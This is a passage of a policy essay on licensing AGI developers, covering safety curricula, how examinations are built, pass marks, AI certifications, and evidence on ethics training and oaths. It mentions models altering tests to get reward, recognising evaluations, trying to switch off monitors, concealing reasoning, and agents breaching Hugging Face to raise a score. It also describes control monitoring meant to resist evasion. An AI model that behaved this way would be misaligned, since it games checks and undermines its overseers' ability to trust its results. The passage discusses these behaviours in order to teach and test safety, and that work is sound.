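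New licensing laws commonly "grandfather" current workers, letting them continue without meeting the new requirements. Kleiner and Soltas note that the costs then fall on later entrants, which fits with established workers often supporting licensing. Han and Kleiner found that the longer a licence had existed, the more these grandfathered workers earned. Grandfathering AGI developers would exempt the people who are building the systems now. A useful law would have to give them a deadline to qualify, which their employers would have strong reasons to oppose.

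## What a curriculum would contain and whether it can be examined

ACM refused to help Texas write an examination because nobody knew how to test whether a person would write safe programs. The same objection may apply to an examination for AGI developers, depending on what it covers. Several organisations now teach technical AI safety and publish their course outlines, and security bodies sell examinations on protecting AI systems. These provide enough material to draft a syllabus and see which parts an examiner could mark.

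### Who teaches AI safety now

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course that takes 30 hours. Participants read and write for two or three hours per unit, then discuss the material with about eight others and an AI safety expert. BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic start-up, has trained more than 10,000 people through its courses since 2022.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a full-time programming course in London. ARENA's (2026) call for applicants to its ninth course, which ran in October and November 2026, lists an optional week on neural networks, a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and a final week for a research project. MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026) describes a ten-week fellowship, mostly in Berkeley, in which people do research under mentors at organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Math for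 AI safety* (2026) recommends ARENA to mathematicians for engineering, MATS for a first research project, and the Iliad Intensive, a month-long course, for theory. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from the MIT student group MAIA, has the fullest topic list, a week-by-week outline of an eight-week reading group.

These programmes attract people who already want to work on safety. ARENA chooses applicants partly by how likely they are to go into AI safety instead of general AI development, and it made offers to 30 of the 571 applicants for its June 2026 course. A licensing requirement would also apply to pretraining engineers who have never wanted to study safety, and the results of these courses are weak evidence of how much those engineers would learn.

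ARENA and MATS also don't end in an examination. ARENA participants rate their own competence before and after the course. In ARENA's (2026) impact report on the June course, their average rating in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. MATS fellows write a research plan and present their work at a symposium. That is enough for a mentor who sees a fellow every week, but a licensing board would need a result that someone who doesn't know the candidate could check.

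Universities reach far more future developers. ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) jointly recommend a curriculum for computer science degrees. The 2023 edition has 17 knowledge areas, including AI, security, and "Society, Ethics, and the Profession". It is a good foundation, but it is meant for all computing students and wouldn't prepare anyone to train a frontier model.

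### A syllabus in ten modules

A course for AGI developers could begin with how models come to pursue goals that nobody intended, which takes up two of MAIA's eight weeks. Developers usually reward a model for something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. A model rewarded for passing software tests, for example, may learn to alter the tests instead of writing working software. Even a well-chosen reward can produce the wrong goal if that goal earns the same reward as the intended one in training but leads to different behavior later. Researchers have documented both problems, and a candidate should be able to spot them in an example. Researchers disagree about whether a much more capable system would hide such a goal or seek power to pursue it, so an examiner could fairly ask candidates to explain the arguments but not to give a single correct answer.

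The second module would cover evaluation. At ARENA, participants write their own benchmark, build agents (models that act through software tools) and try to draw out abilities that a model doesn't show at first. The statistics are settled. If a model behaves well in 300 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1% of cases like those, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. That rate would allow up to about 10,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation assumes that the model behaves in the trial as it would in use. Some models can detect that they are being tested, which MAIA teaches as "evaluation awareness", and experts have not agreed on how to discount a reassuring result to account for this.

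Monitoring and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might reveal what tests miss. ARENA teaches linear probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. MAIA adds AI control, which means designing the monitoring to work even if a model tries to evade it. An examiner can mark how well someone uses these tools, but what the results prove is disputed. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from an event for the US National Science Foundation, concluded that the best models did not provide adequate safety guarantees. Participants were still discussing which safety properties could be stated rigorously.

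The security of model weights is much more settled, because ISC2, the non-profit that issues the CISSP security credential, and similar bodies have examined people in security for decades. A module could borrow from the workshop topics in ISC2's *Members at the Center of Building Our AI Security Certification* (2026), which include data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and model extraction (copying a model by querying it many times). It is unclear whether a company could keep out the intelligence service of a large country. But leaving the weights on an unprotected server is plainly incompetent, and a test can identify engineers who would do it.

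On misuse, MAIA covers bioterrorism and cyberwarfare, and BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* lists a 50-minute lesson on breaking the "kill chain", the series of steps an attacker has to complete. Researchers are still studying how much a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, and one MATS mentor offers projects on the question. The misuse module has to teach engineers to recognise a dangerous answer without teaching them to produce one, which is awkward. It would probably leave the biology to specialists and focus on teaching engineers when to call them.

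Risk analysis has the longest history outside AI. The Center for AI Safety's textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* covers loss of control, misalignment and malicious use with concepts from existing research fields, according to *Self study*, an online directory of AI safety courses. One such concept is that safeguards can fail together. Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad actions will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Students would then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in older industries know how to write one. For a frontier model, developers can argue with some confidence that the system is too weak to do a certain kind of harm, but there is no agreement on what evidence would be enough once it is capable of that harm.

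Incident reporting would be a short module. The AI audit exam from ISACA, a professional body for auditors and security managers, already includes incident response for AI systems (*What is covered on the AAIA exam?*). Candidates can learn to contain a problem, preserve the records and notify the right people. Experts may still disagree about what counts as an incident, such as when a model tries to switch off its monitor during a test but harms nobody.

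Research ethics would cover the consent of people who test models or supply data, and whether to publish a dangerous finding. Ethics committees have long experience with consent, but publication is harder to judge because the same paper may help both defenders and attackers. Many of the experts in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) wanted teachers to include ethics in technical courses, as Gil and Selman had recommended six years earlier. Teachers could have students discuss whether to run an experiment before teaching them how to run it.

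The law module could use MAIA's week on liability, export controls and the regulation of computing power. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), a design for a university course, teaches the technical basics and case studies such as COMPAS before governance, an order that would suit lawyers better than pretraining engineers. Examiners can mark legal questions easily, since a reporting duty either applies or doesn't. But they would need a different exam for each country and would have to revise it whenever the law changed.

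The last module would cover the duty to speak up. ACM's code of ethics already obliges members to report signs of system risks that might lead to harm, but none of the course outlines above gives the subject its own unit. An engineer should know whom to approach inside the company, what whistleblower laws protect and how to write a dissent that a busy executive will understand. Students could practise with a colleague playing an impatient manager. An examiner can test whether students know the procedure, but that wouldn't show whether they would follow it at work.

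No existing programme covers all ten modules. The safety courses cover little on security, incident reporting or employees' duties, and the security examinations cover little on unintended goals. Together, these courses and examinations show that ACM's objection holds for only part of the syllabus. An examiner could already set fair questions on security, reporting and law, and on the technical skills used in evaluation and monitoring. Controlling a system more capable than its makers is an unsolved problem, so an examiner could only check that candidates know it is unsolved. That is still worth checking, because an engineer who thinks it has been solved is dangerous.

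### How an examination is built

Testing bodies decide how many questions each subject gets from a job-task analysis, a survey of what practitioners do, rather than from a syllabus. In the process ISC2 (2024) described, volunteer experts first revise the list of tasks and skills, and certification holders then rate each one for importance and frequency. A second group of volunteers turns the ratings into a blueprint, which gives the share of questions for each domain. ISC2's *CSSLP Certification Exam Outline*, for people who work on secure software, gives architecture and design 15% of the exam's 125 questions, or about 19.

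For AGI, this method could give too little weight to rare emergencies. Suppose a testing body scored each task by multiplying its importance by its frequency, each on a scale of one to five. Cleaning training data might score 3 × 5 = 15, and responding to a theft of the weights 5 × 1 = 5. The examination would then have three times as many questions on cleaning data as on responding to a theft. The most dangerous situations in AGI development are rare, and some have never happened, so a survey of daily work would leave them out almost entirely. A legislature or board could fix this by reserving a share of the questions for rare emergencies, whatever the survey found.

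Writing the questions takes many people. IEEE Computer Society's *Certification Examination Development* describes the three-year process of building the society's voluntary software certification. Between 20 and 30 practitioners wrote questions at a three-day meeting, and a second group of 12 to 15, half of them new to the process, reviewed every question. More than 200 people sat a trial version. Analysts then looked for faulty questions, such as those that strong candidates got wrong and weak ones got right. CompTIA, which certifies IT workers, estimates in *Exam Development* that one examination needs 5,000 hours of experts' time, about two and a half years' work for one person.

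The last step is setting the cut score, the mark that separates passing from failing. Most testing bodies mentioned here use the Angoff method or a variant of it. ASPPB's *How an Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology® (EPPP) Item is Developed* describes how it works for the psychology licensing examination. Each expert on a panel estimates how likely a minimally competent candidate is to answer each question correctly. If the estimates for 100 questions average 0.68, such a candidate should get about 68 right, and 68 becomes the cut score.

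ISC2 is now following these steps for an AI security certification, much faster than usual. ISC2 (2021) put the minimum time for its examination cycle at 15 months, including six to nine for the job-task analysis. ISC2 (2026) announced that work on the AI examination began on 15 July 2026, with a pilot due by the end of the year. By 26 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), ISC2 had surveyed 10,000 professionals and published six domains: AI and security fundamentals; governance, including ethics and legal compliance; data and model protection; secure system design and access control; operations and incident response; and testing for threats throughout a system's life.

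ISC2 wanted 3,000 volunteers for the pilot in December 2026 and plans to launch the certification in early 2027 if the pilot goes well. An experienced organisation with thousands of volunteers can evidently build an AI examination in well under a year. The pilot results will show whether working this quickly harmed the examination.

This examination would suit the security staff of a frontier developer better than the people who train the models. None of its six domains covers models that pursue unintended goals. Few pretraining researchers would qualify, because candidates need four years of experience, including two in cybersecurity, unless they hold CISSP or one of a few other ISC2 credentials.

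There would also be too few people to build an examination for pretraining staff. The IEEE Computer Society wanted at least 300 completed surveys, and the panel that set its passing score could not include anyone who had helped with the earlier stages. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they compete with one another and keep their methods secret. The national software engineering examination drew 81 candidates in its first five sittings, and an examination for pretraining staff might not have many more potential candidates. A single examination for everyone in a covered role, with optional papers for specialists, would be easier to run.

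### A sample question

Examiners can test judgement as well as facts by describing a situation. An invented example for the evaluation module could read as follows.

> A company will give its staff access to a new model in two days. Its policy requires extra security for any model that completes 15% or more of a set of hacking tasks. The model completed 22 of 200, or 11%. In 120 runs, its written reasoning included a remark that the task looked like a test, and it completed 6 of those (5%). It completed 16 of the other 80 (20%). What should the evaluator do first?
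>
> A. Report 11% and clear the model for release.
>
> B. Discard the 120 runs and report 20%.
>
> C. Report both figures, explain that the tests don't show the model to be below 15%, and ask for more realistic tests before release.
>
> D. Train the model to stop remarking on tests, then repeat the tests.

The best answer is C. A relies on an average that hides the problem. B attracts cautious candidates, but the other 80 tasks may have been easier, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. D removes the warning sign but may not change the behaviour. The question tests whether a candidate knows about evaluation awareness, can read a result critically and knows to report bad news before a deadline. It can't show whether the candidate would do so under pressure from a manager.

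If an examination contained only such questions, candidates would soon learn to pick the answer that sounds safest. Some questions would therefore need a wrong option that is overcautious, such as shutting down a whole project over a harmless software fault. Candidates would also have to take the examination in a supervised room, because a current AI model could probably answer this question for them. Universities offer little guidance on supervised testing. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) found that courses in the field mostly assessed practical work, and only a small minority had a supervised test.

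A practical test would give a board more evidence of a candidate's ability than a multiple-choice paper. ARENA teaches participants about "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault. An examiner could give each candidate a small model with a hidden flaw and a day to find it, then ask how confident they are in the result. Marking would be fair because the examiner would already know the answer. But the test would cost far more than a multiple-choice paper, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

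### Where to set the pass mark

Every examination fails some competent people and passes some who are not competent, and raising the pass mark increases the first error while reducing the second. Suppose that 5,000 people take a licensing examination, 4,000 of them competent, and that it passes 90% of the competent candidates and 30% of the rest. It fails 400 competent people, and 300 of the 3,900 who pass (7.7%) are not competent. A board that wants fewer incompetent people to pass could raise the pass mark, so that 80% of competent candidates and 10% of the others pass. Alternatively, a board could keep the lower pass mark and let everyone who failed try again, with the same chances as before.

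| | Lower mark | Higher mark | Lower mark with one resit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent people who pass | 3,600 | 3,200 | 3,960 |
| Competent people refused | 400 | 800 | 40 |
| Others who pass | 300 | 100 | 510 |
| Share of passes who are not competent | 7.7% | 3.0% | 11.4% |

The higher pass mark excludes another 400 competent people to keep out 200 who are not competent. That is a poor trade-off for most jobs, but perhaps a good one for the person who signs off the release of a frontier model. Allowing a resit means that very few competent candidates fail through bad luck, but more incompetent ones pass. With unlimited resits almost everybody would eventually pass, so a board would have to limit attempts or require more training between them.

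In practice, nobody can fill in this table without a separate way of telling who is competent. Medical boards could in principle compare doctors' examination marks with what later happens to their patients, but AGI developers have no such record because nobody has handled an AGI yet. The Angoff panel must likewise imagine a minimally competent AGI developer without having met one. Choi observes that experts disagree about what AI builders owe the public, and panels with different views on this would set different pass marks. The 90% and 30% would therefore be guesses for the parts of the syllabus that matter most, although a board could measure them fairly well for security or incident reporting.

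### The certificates already on sale

Many AI credentials are available today. ITPro's *How AI certification can help employees climb the career ladder* (2026) compares four entry-level exams from technology companies.

| Examination | Questions | Price | Valid for | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Certified AI Practitioner | 65 | $100 | 3 years | Analysts, managers and IT support |
| Google Generative AI Leader | 50–60 | $99 | 3 years | Anyone who wants business-level knowledge |
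| Databricks Certified Generative AI Engineer Associate | 45 | $200 | 2 years | People who build applications on Databricks |
| Nvidia Certified Associate Generative AI LLMs | 50–60 | $125 | 2 years | People learning to build AI applications |

These are certifications in the sense used here because candidates have to pass a test, but the tests have little to do with AGI. They cover using AI or building products on top of it, and some of the content concerns the seller's own products. The Databricks examination is the closest to engineering, and Databricks recommends six months of practical experience for it. A frontier developer would learn almost nothing about an applicant from any of the four.

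The security certifications are more demanding but are meant for a different audience. INE (2026), a training company, designed its AI security examination for people "who are not AI engineers". EC-Council (2026), known for its ethical hacking certification, launched four AI examinations in February, including one on attacking AI systems and one on governance and ethics. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* describes a security management examination with 90 questions and 31% of the marks for governance. ISACA's audit examination allots 46% to AI operations, which covers testing, supervision and incident response. The audit examination would be a reasonable starting point for the outside auditors whom governments may soon rely on, though it was not written for frontier models.

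ITPro cites research by Revelio Labs in which workers with an entry-level AI certification earned $79,800 on average, against $72,300 for those without one. Certified workers may well differ in other ways, so the certificate need not have caused the difference. Credentials can also become less useful as their number grows. *Business judgement, AI proficiency key as cyber defender roles evolve*, in The Straits Times, reports that Singapore found the wide range of cybersecurity certifications had made it hard for employers to judge workers' ability. Singapore will try out a voluntary common accreditation framework for two years from the second quarter of 2027. Governments that wanted a credential for AGI developers would do better to recognise a single one from the start.

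### How fast the content dates

ARENA (2026) warned in the report on its January 2026 course that leading techniques in AI safety can become obsolete "within a matter of months". Right after the course, it finished its largest expansion of material yet, with a new chapter of five exercise sets that each take a day or two. It also planned to hire someone full-time to keep the content current. But much of the course didn't change. Participants in both January and October studied how neural networks learn from their errors, how to build a language model and how to train one with rewards. The new material mostly covered particular methods of looking inside models.

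ISC2 normally revises its examinations every three years. If a fifth of the still-current questions went out of date each year, 49% (1 − 0.8^3) would be out of date by the next revision. If only a twentieth did, 14% would be. An examination for AGI developers should therefore consist mostly of slow-moving material, such as sampling error, reward design, access control and the duty to report, and leave the newest tools to training courses. ISC2 already follows this principle. Casey Marks, then its chief product officer, said in 2021 that its examinations were meant to be cutting edge but not "bleeding edge". However, such an examination would lag behind on methods for controlling the newest systems, where a mistake could do the most harm.

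Renewal would have to fill that gap, but the usual requirement for continuing education wouldn't. Holders of ISACA's AI security credential renew it every three years this way, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*. Continuing education is mostly measured in hours. ISC2 also gives credits for helping to write its examinations. An engineer could earn enough credits from webinars without learning that a monitoring method they rely on no longer works.

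For AGI developers, a better system would have an annual test on the year's changes, perhaps an hour long, and a practical test on a recent model every two or three years. A board would also need a way to warn every licence holder immediately when researchers discredited a method. Surveys could help the board notice such changes. ISC2 already sends its members a short survey every two months to find out which new tools have become standard.

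If rewriting a fifth of the examination for each annual test took a fifth of CompTIA's 5,000 hours, it would need 1,000 hours of experts' time a year, about half a full-time job. A frontier developer could easily pay for that, but few people could do the work, because only those doing the research know what changed in the past year. Most of them work for the companies whose staff would sit the test, and those companies would have to let them tell the board about failures that the companies might prefer to keep quiet.

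## Whether training and oaths change what developers do

A course or an oath makes AGI safer only if developers behave differently at work afterwards. A board can test whether they know the reporting rules and, with good questions, it can test their judgement. Researchers have mostly measured knowledge and judgement too, and the few who measured conduct mostly studied people who sell financial products.

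### What ethics courses achieve

American research bodies began requiring ethics training for grant holders in the early 1990s, after serious cases of misconduct, so researchers have had three decades to study how to teach it. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) combined 75 results from 30 studies and analysed each kind of learning separately, whereas earlier reviews had pooled them.

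The average effect on knowledge was 0.64 standard deviations, which would lift a typical participant above about 74% of people who hadn't taken the course. The effect on judgement, meaning how well people justify decisions on ethical problems, was 0.41, or 0.33 after adjusting for studies that probably went unpublished. In 2017, Watts and colleagues also found a larger effect on knowledge (0.78) than on moral judgement (0.25).

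The effect on behaviour was 0.69, the largest of all, but it deserves little weight because it came from five results covering 121 people, and "behaviour" included what people planned to do and how confident they felt about doing it. One of the measures was whether participants filled in a questionnaire carelessly.

The teaching method made a large difference. Courses in which learners discussed cases as detached observers improved judgement by only 0.13 on average, compared with 0.63 for courses in which they worked out what they would do themselves and dealt with the emotions involved. Teaching codes and guidelines helped people know the rules but didn't improve their judgement. This suggests that AGI developers would improve their judgement more by practising dissent with a colleague playing an impatient manager than by spending an hour on the company's policies.

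Earlier reviews by Antes and colleagues and by Watts and colleagues found that teaching ethics within other courses had smaller effects than separate ethics courses. This weakens the case for Gil and Selman's proposal to cover ethics throughout computer science, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the reviews did not separate knowledge from judgement. A university that can choose only one approach might do better with a separate course.

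Baum feared that compulsion would breed resentment, but there is little sign of that in these figures. Compulsory courses had an average effect of 0.59 on a combined measure of attitudes, behaviour and alertness to ethical problems, compared with 0.39 for voluntary courses that an institution ran for its own people. On judgement, the average effect was 0.37 for compulsory courses and 0.63 for the voluntary ones. The estimates are too uncertain to say that either kind is better.

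The quality of the underlying studies is a bigger worry. In Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016), two reviewers of the research complained that many studies used unvalidated scoring systems. Some studies described their courses only by the number and length of the sessions, which is too little detail to repeat them. Training on plagiarism did better than general training. Plagiarism is a narrow offence with fairly clear rules, and the closest equivalents for AGI developers are rules such as never copying model weights to a personal laptop.

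### A code of ethics and eleven decisions

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran the most relevant experiment on people who write software, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

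All participants read 11 descriptions of ethical problems, such as whether to take the company's source code home on a personal hard drive, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Among both students and professionals, those who had seen the code of ethics did not answer any of the 11 significantly differently from those who had not.

Hadley cites this as evidence that a code of ethics doesn't affect practitioners just by existing. That is fair, but the experiment can't support a much stronger conclusion. The comparison group had also just heard that ethics mattered at the company. The two groups of professionals had only 49 and 56 people, so a real difference between 50% and 65% would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did, partly because the software engineering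 researchers they interviewed in a pilot were reluctant to discuss dilemmas they had faced.

One of the 11 problems resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write software of that kind, and students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. It appears from the published counts that 42 of the 105 professionals agreed to write it, and that 21 of those 42 had seen the code of ethics.

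The students who remembered the scandal may have already cared more about ethics, so remembering it may not have caused their refusals. McNamara and colleagues still think that linking decisions to well-known cases may work better than a code of ethics. Frontier AI now has such cases too. For example, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face while trying to improve a test score.

### An examination that changed conduct

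The best evidence for training comes from a licensing examination for American investment advisers. In 2010 its designers moved some of the coverage from rules and ethics to technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions. Those who had passed the version with more ethics coverage were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. The data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019).

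This evidence concerns actual workplace misconduct, and the effect comes from a compulsory test like the one Sharma wants for AI engineers. Advisers who had passed the ethics-heavy version were also more likely to leave firms going through scandals, and these departures predicted further scandals. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that training can make people value their reputation more and feel worse about committing misconduct.

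The result may not carry over to AGI. Advisers work under long-established rules, and their misconduct can leave a complaint or disciplinary record that researchers can count, whereas a pretraining engineer who ignores a worrying result may leave no record. The examiners also knew the right answers to their questions, but nobody yet knows the right answers for controlling an AGI.

Training on the job has a less encouraging record. In a study by Harms, staff at a Dutch bank went through an ethics programme, and people posing as customers then asked them for advice. The study found a good deal of unethical advice and no effect from the programme. The results may differ because the American advisers studied ethics before they had sales targets, while the Dutch staff went back to targets they already had.

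Ethics teaching has changed conduct when people were free to act on it. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* cites two randomised trials by Schwitzgebel and colleagues in which students ate less meat at a local restaurant after classes on animal ethics. But the students were choosing their own lunch, so they didn't need a manager's permission and nobody else could undo their decision.

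Surveys of working researchers have produced conflicting results. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey in Ethiopia, found no significant link between earlier ethics training and misconduct, and cites studies pointing in both directions. Such surveys are weak evidence either way, since departments with a misconduct problem may be more likely to send people on courses.

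### Oaths in a tax game

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their earnings, and paid 35% of the reported amount as tax to the Red Cross. They could lie without consequence (Scientific American, *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*). The game measured conduct, but the sums were small and no employer was involved.

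| Oath | People who cheated | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| The same promise, sworn on one's honour | 28.1% | 18.5% |
| Promise made to earn fellow citizens' trust | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| Promise plus an acknowledgement that misreporting is forbidden | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| Promise to be honest when reporting income from this task | 18.5% | 11.6% |

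Ten of the 21 oaths produced a statistically significant improvement, though the average effect was only 0.09 standard deviations. Solemn language did not make a plain promise more effective. The most effective oath named the act that people were about to perform, and it nearly halved the lost tax. This favours narrow promises, such as Suskind's on control, over the Oxford Oath's broader promise to build with restraint. A promise about an engineer's current task, such as having read all the failed test runs, might work better still.

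Participants who swore just before reporting their income were slightly more honest than those who swore before the sorting task. These two moments were close together, whereas a professional oath is supposed to last a career.

Other experiments give similar results. An earlier meta-analysis, which Zickfeld and colleagues cite, estimated the effect of honesty oaths and pledges at 0.27, or as little as 0.14 after correction for unpublished studies. Field studies have had mixed or null results. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an effect of 0.13 across several studies, but in one of them the oath made people less honest.

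In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, future managers played a game in which they could send another player a false message. Signing an oath cut dishonest messages from 56% to 41%. The oath worked much better against lies that hurt the other player than against lies that benefited both. An oath may therefore be weakest when an engineer plays down a bad test result to keep a launch on schedule, because that usually benefits the whole team.

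The earlier assumption was that an oath and some peer pressure would halve each engineer's 0.2 chance of accepting work that a colleague had refused. These figures allow a rough check. In the tax game, the average oath cut the share of people who cheated by about a fifth. The same cut would reduce each engineer's chance to 0.16, and the chance that a company asking ten engineers finds a replacement from 0.89 to about 0.83. The best oath would reduce the company's chance to about 0.72. Refusing was only just worthwhile at 0.89, so even the average oath would strengthen the case for it. This assumes that people who become more honest about small sums also become braver about their jobs, which nobody has shown.

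### The Dutch bankers' oath

After the banking crisis, the Netherlands introduced a compulsory oath for bank staff, which has applied across the industry since 2015. Bankers promise, among other things, to make the customer's interests central, and are personally accountable for keeping the promise. Loonen and Rutgers (2016), in *Swearing to be a Good Banker*, point out that the government had no empirical study to support this drastic measure. According to Dutch News' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016), they questioned 800 bankers and found that trust in the oath did not seem very high.

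Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested the oath by sending 51 professional auditors to 201 bank branches. Each auditor posed as a customer who had €12,000 in savings and wanted €8,000 for a car. A loan mainly benefited the bank, because the customer could pay cash and still keep the reserve of about €3,800 that a Dutch institute for household finance recommended. All the advisers should have sworn the oath, but 46.3% of those who got no reminder of it put the loan first.

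The share fell to 29.9% when the auditor began by asking what the bankers' oath was for. Asking instead how the bank protected its customers' interests had no such effect. So mentioning the oath did more than make advisers think about customers, perhaps because an adviser expects a customer who knows about the oath to complain. Dutch regulators and policy experts had predicted that the reminder would have a larger effect.

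The experiment tested the reminder, not the oath itself, because it had no unsworn bankers for comparison. The result still offers a useful hint for AGI developers. Without a reminder, nearly half the sworn advisers sold loans that customers didn't need, but noticeably fewer did when a customer asked about the oath as they were deciding. Frontier developers rarely have a customer present when they decide to launch a system, so an outside auditor or a colleague would have to ask the question at the launch meeting.

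An oath might also reassure the public, though perhaps it shouldn't. In a laboratory market run by Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023), an oath was neither necessary nor sufficient for investors to trust an adviser, and in the end they relied on experience.

### Developers who know and carry on

All these methods assume that developers need to know more or care more. But developers may already know and care, and carry on because of their incentives. Volkswagen's engineers objected to the test-evading software, but they complained to management rather than the authorities, and the company sold the cars anyway.

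The same thing seems to be happening in frontier AI. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This is the social dilemma of Strümke and colleagues at the level of companies. The signatories evidently understood the danger, but they kept working while asking the government to act.

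Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes. A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) that month said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the researcher is right, the best-informed people are the most worried, and their companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. That would suggest ignorance is not the main problem, since if it were, the best-informed people should be the least willing to keep building.

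By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to an Axios report summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problem could be fixed. Some feared executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back releases even at a cost, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay them.

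This evidence is suggestive but thin. Axios had more than two dozen sources, who may overrepresent worried people because they are more likely to talk to a reporter. A petition doesn't show what colleagues who declined to sign think. However, some people may also hide their concern because they fear the consequences. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. People who won't put their name to a statement that their own chief executive may have signed are unlikely to defy a manager over a test.

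Engineers who are concerned about AGI may still not know how to do their own jobs safely. An engineer can sign the petition and still misread an evaluation, and a course can help with that. But some of the concerns in the November report were about models that conceal their reasoning, and the researcher in Fortune said that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". No course can teach a reliable method before someone discovers it. Better incentives for individual engineers wouldn't provide one either, although they might give researchers more time to look.

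### A trial at the frontier developers

None of these experiments involved people who build frontier models, and in most of them participants gave up very little by being honest. A better trial would copy the Dutch audit and plant problems in developers' ordinary work. For example, an engineer might be asked to clear a model by Friday and given test results showing that it did much worse on the runs where it showed no sign of recognising a test. The researchers would record whether the engineer reported the problem in writing, before the deadline, to somebody who could act on it. A small outside team would keep a list of the planted faults and remove each one before anybody relied on it.

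To separate the effects of knowledge and incentives, the researchers would vary both. They would randomly assign half of the teams to a practical safety course with role play. They would separately give half of the teams, also chosen at random, the power to delay a launch by a week without a manager's consent, so some teams would have both, some one and some neither. If ignorance is the problem, the course should increase reporting whether or not a team can delay a launch. If incentives are the problem, the course should have little effect on reporting by teams without the power to delay.

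If half of untrained engineers would report the problem, detecting a rise to 65% would take about 167 people with the course and 167 without. People in the same team influence one another, so with teams of eight and a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates, the study would need about 284 people in each group, or roughly 570 in all, probably from several companies. Testing whether the course works better for teams that can delay a launch would take about four times as many people, which may be more than the frontier developers could supply.

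Engineers would soon hear that some faults were fake, and they might behave better because they suspected a test, as some AI models do. Staff would have to agree in advance to occasional planted problems without knowing when to expect them. The companies would have an interest in the results, so the researchers should publish their plan beforehand, as Weitzel and Kirchler did, and keep the right to publish whatever they find. They should also repeat the measurement after a year to see whether the course has a lasting effect.

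Even a well-run trial could test only how training affects an engineer's response to problems that researchers can plant, such as a bad test result that they should report. It couldn't show whether the engineer would refuse to start training a model that they thought nobody could control, because no company would let an outsider stage that decision.

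## How a requirement could be enforced and verified

Licensing achieved little in Texas, where the authorities rarely pursued people who worked without a licence. A requirement for AGI developers would have to specify which companies it binds, which staff need the credential, who issues and renews it, who keeps the records and what the penalties are. Other dangerous industries settled most of these questions decades ago, and some of their answers would work for AI.

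### What brings a company under the rule

Legislators could set the threshold for the requirement by computing power, revenue or capability. Computing power has the advantage that a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, so its staff can qualify first. The European Union's AI Act uses a computing threshold, and its strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 FLOP, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU.

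A company could easily get around a carelessly defined computing threshold. It could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and another 9 × 10^24 for later training, then argue that neither run crossed the threshold, although the finished model had taken 1.8 × 10^25 in total. The rule would have to count all the computing power used to train a model, including what went into any earlier model that the company built on.

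Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold exempts students and small firms. But a well-funded company could train a frontier model before it earns any revenue, so revenue works better for deciding who pays the regulator's fees than for deciding whose staff need a licence.

A licensing requirement triggered by a model's capability would come closest to targeting what people fear, but nobody can measure capability until the model exists, and by then unlicensed staff have already built it. The company also usually runs the tests, and would have a reason to hope for a score just under the threshold. Capability would still make a good second trigger. If tests showed that a cheaply trained model was dangerous, anyone who kept working on it could have, for example, 90 days to qualify.

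### Which jobs need the credential

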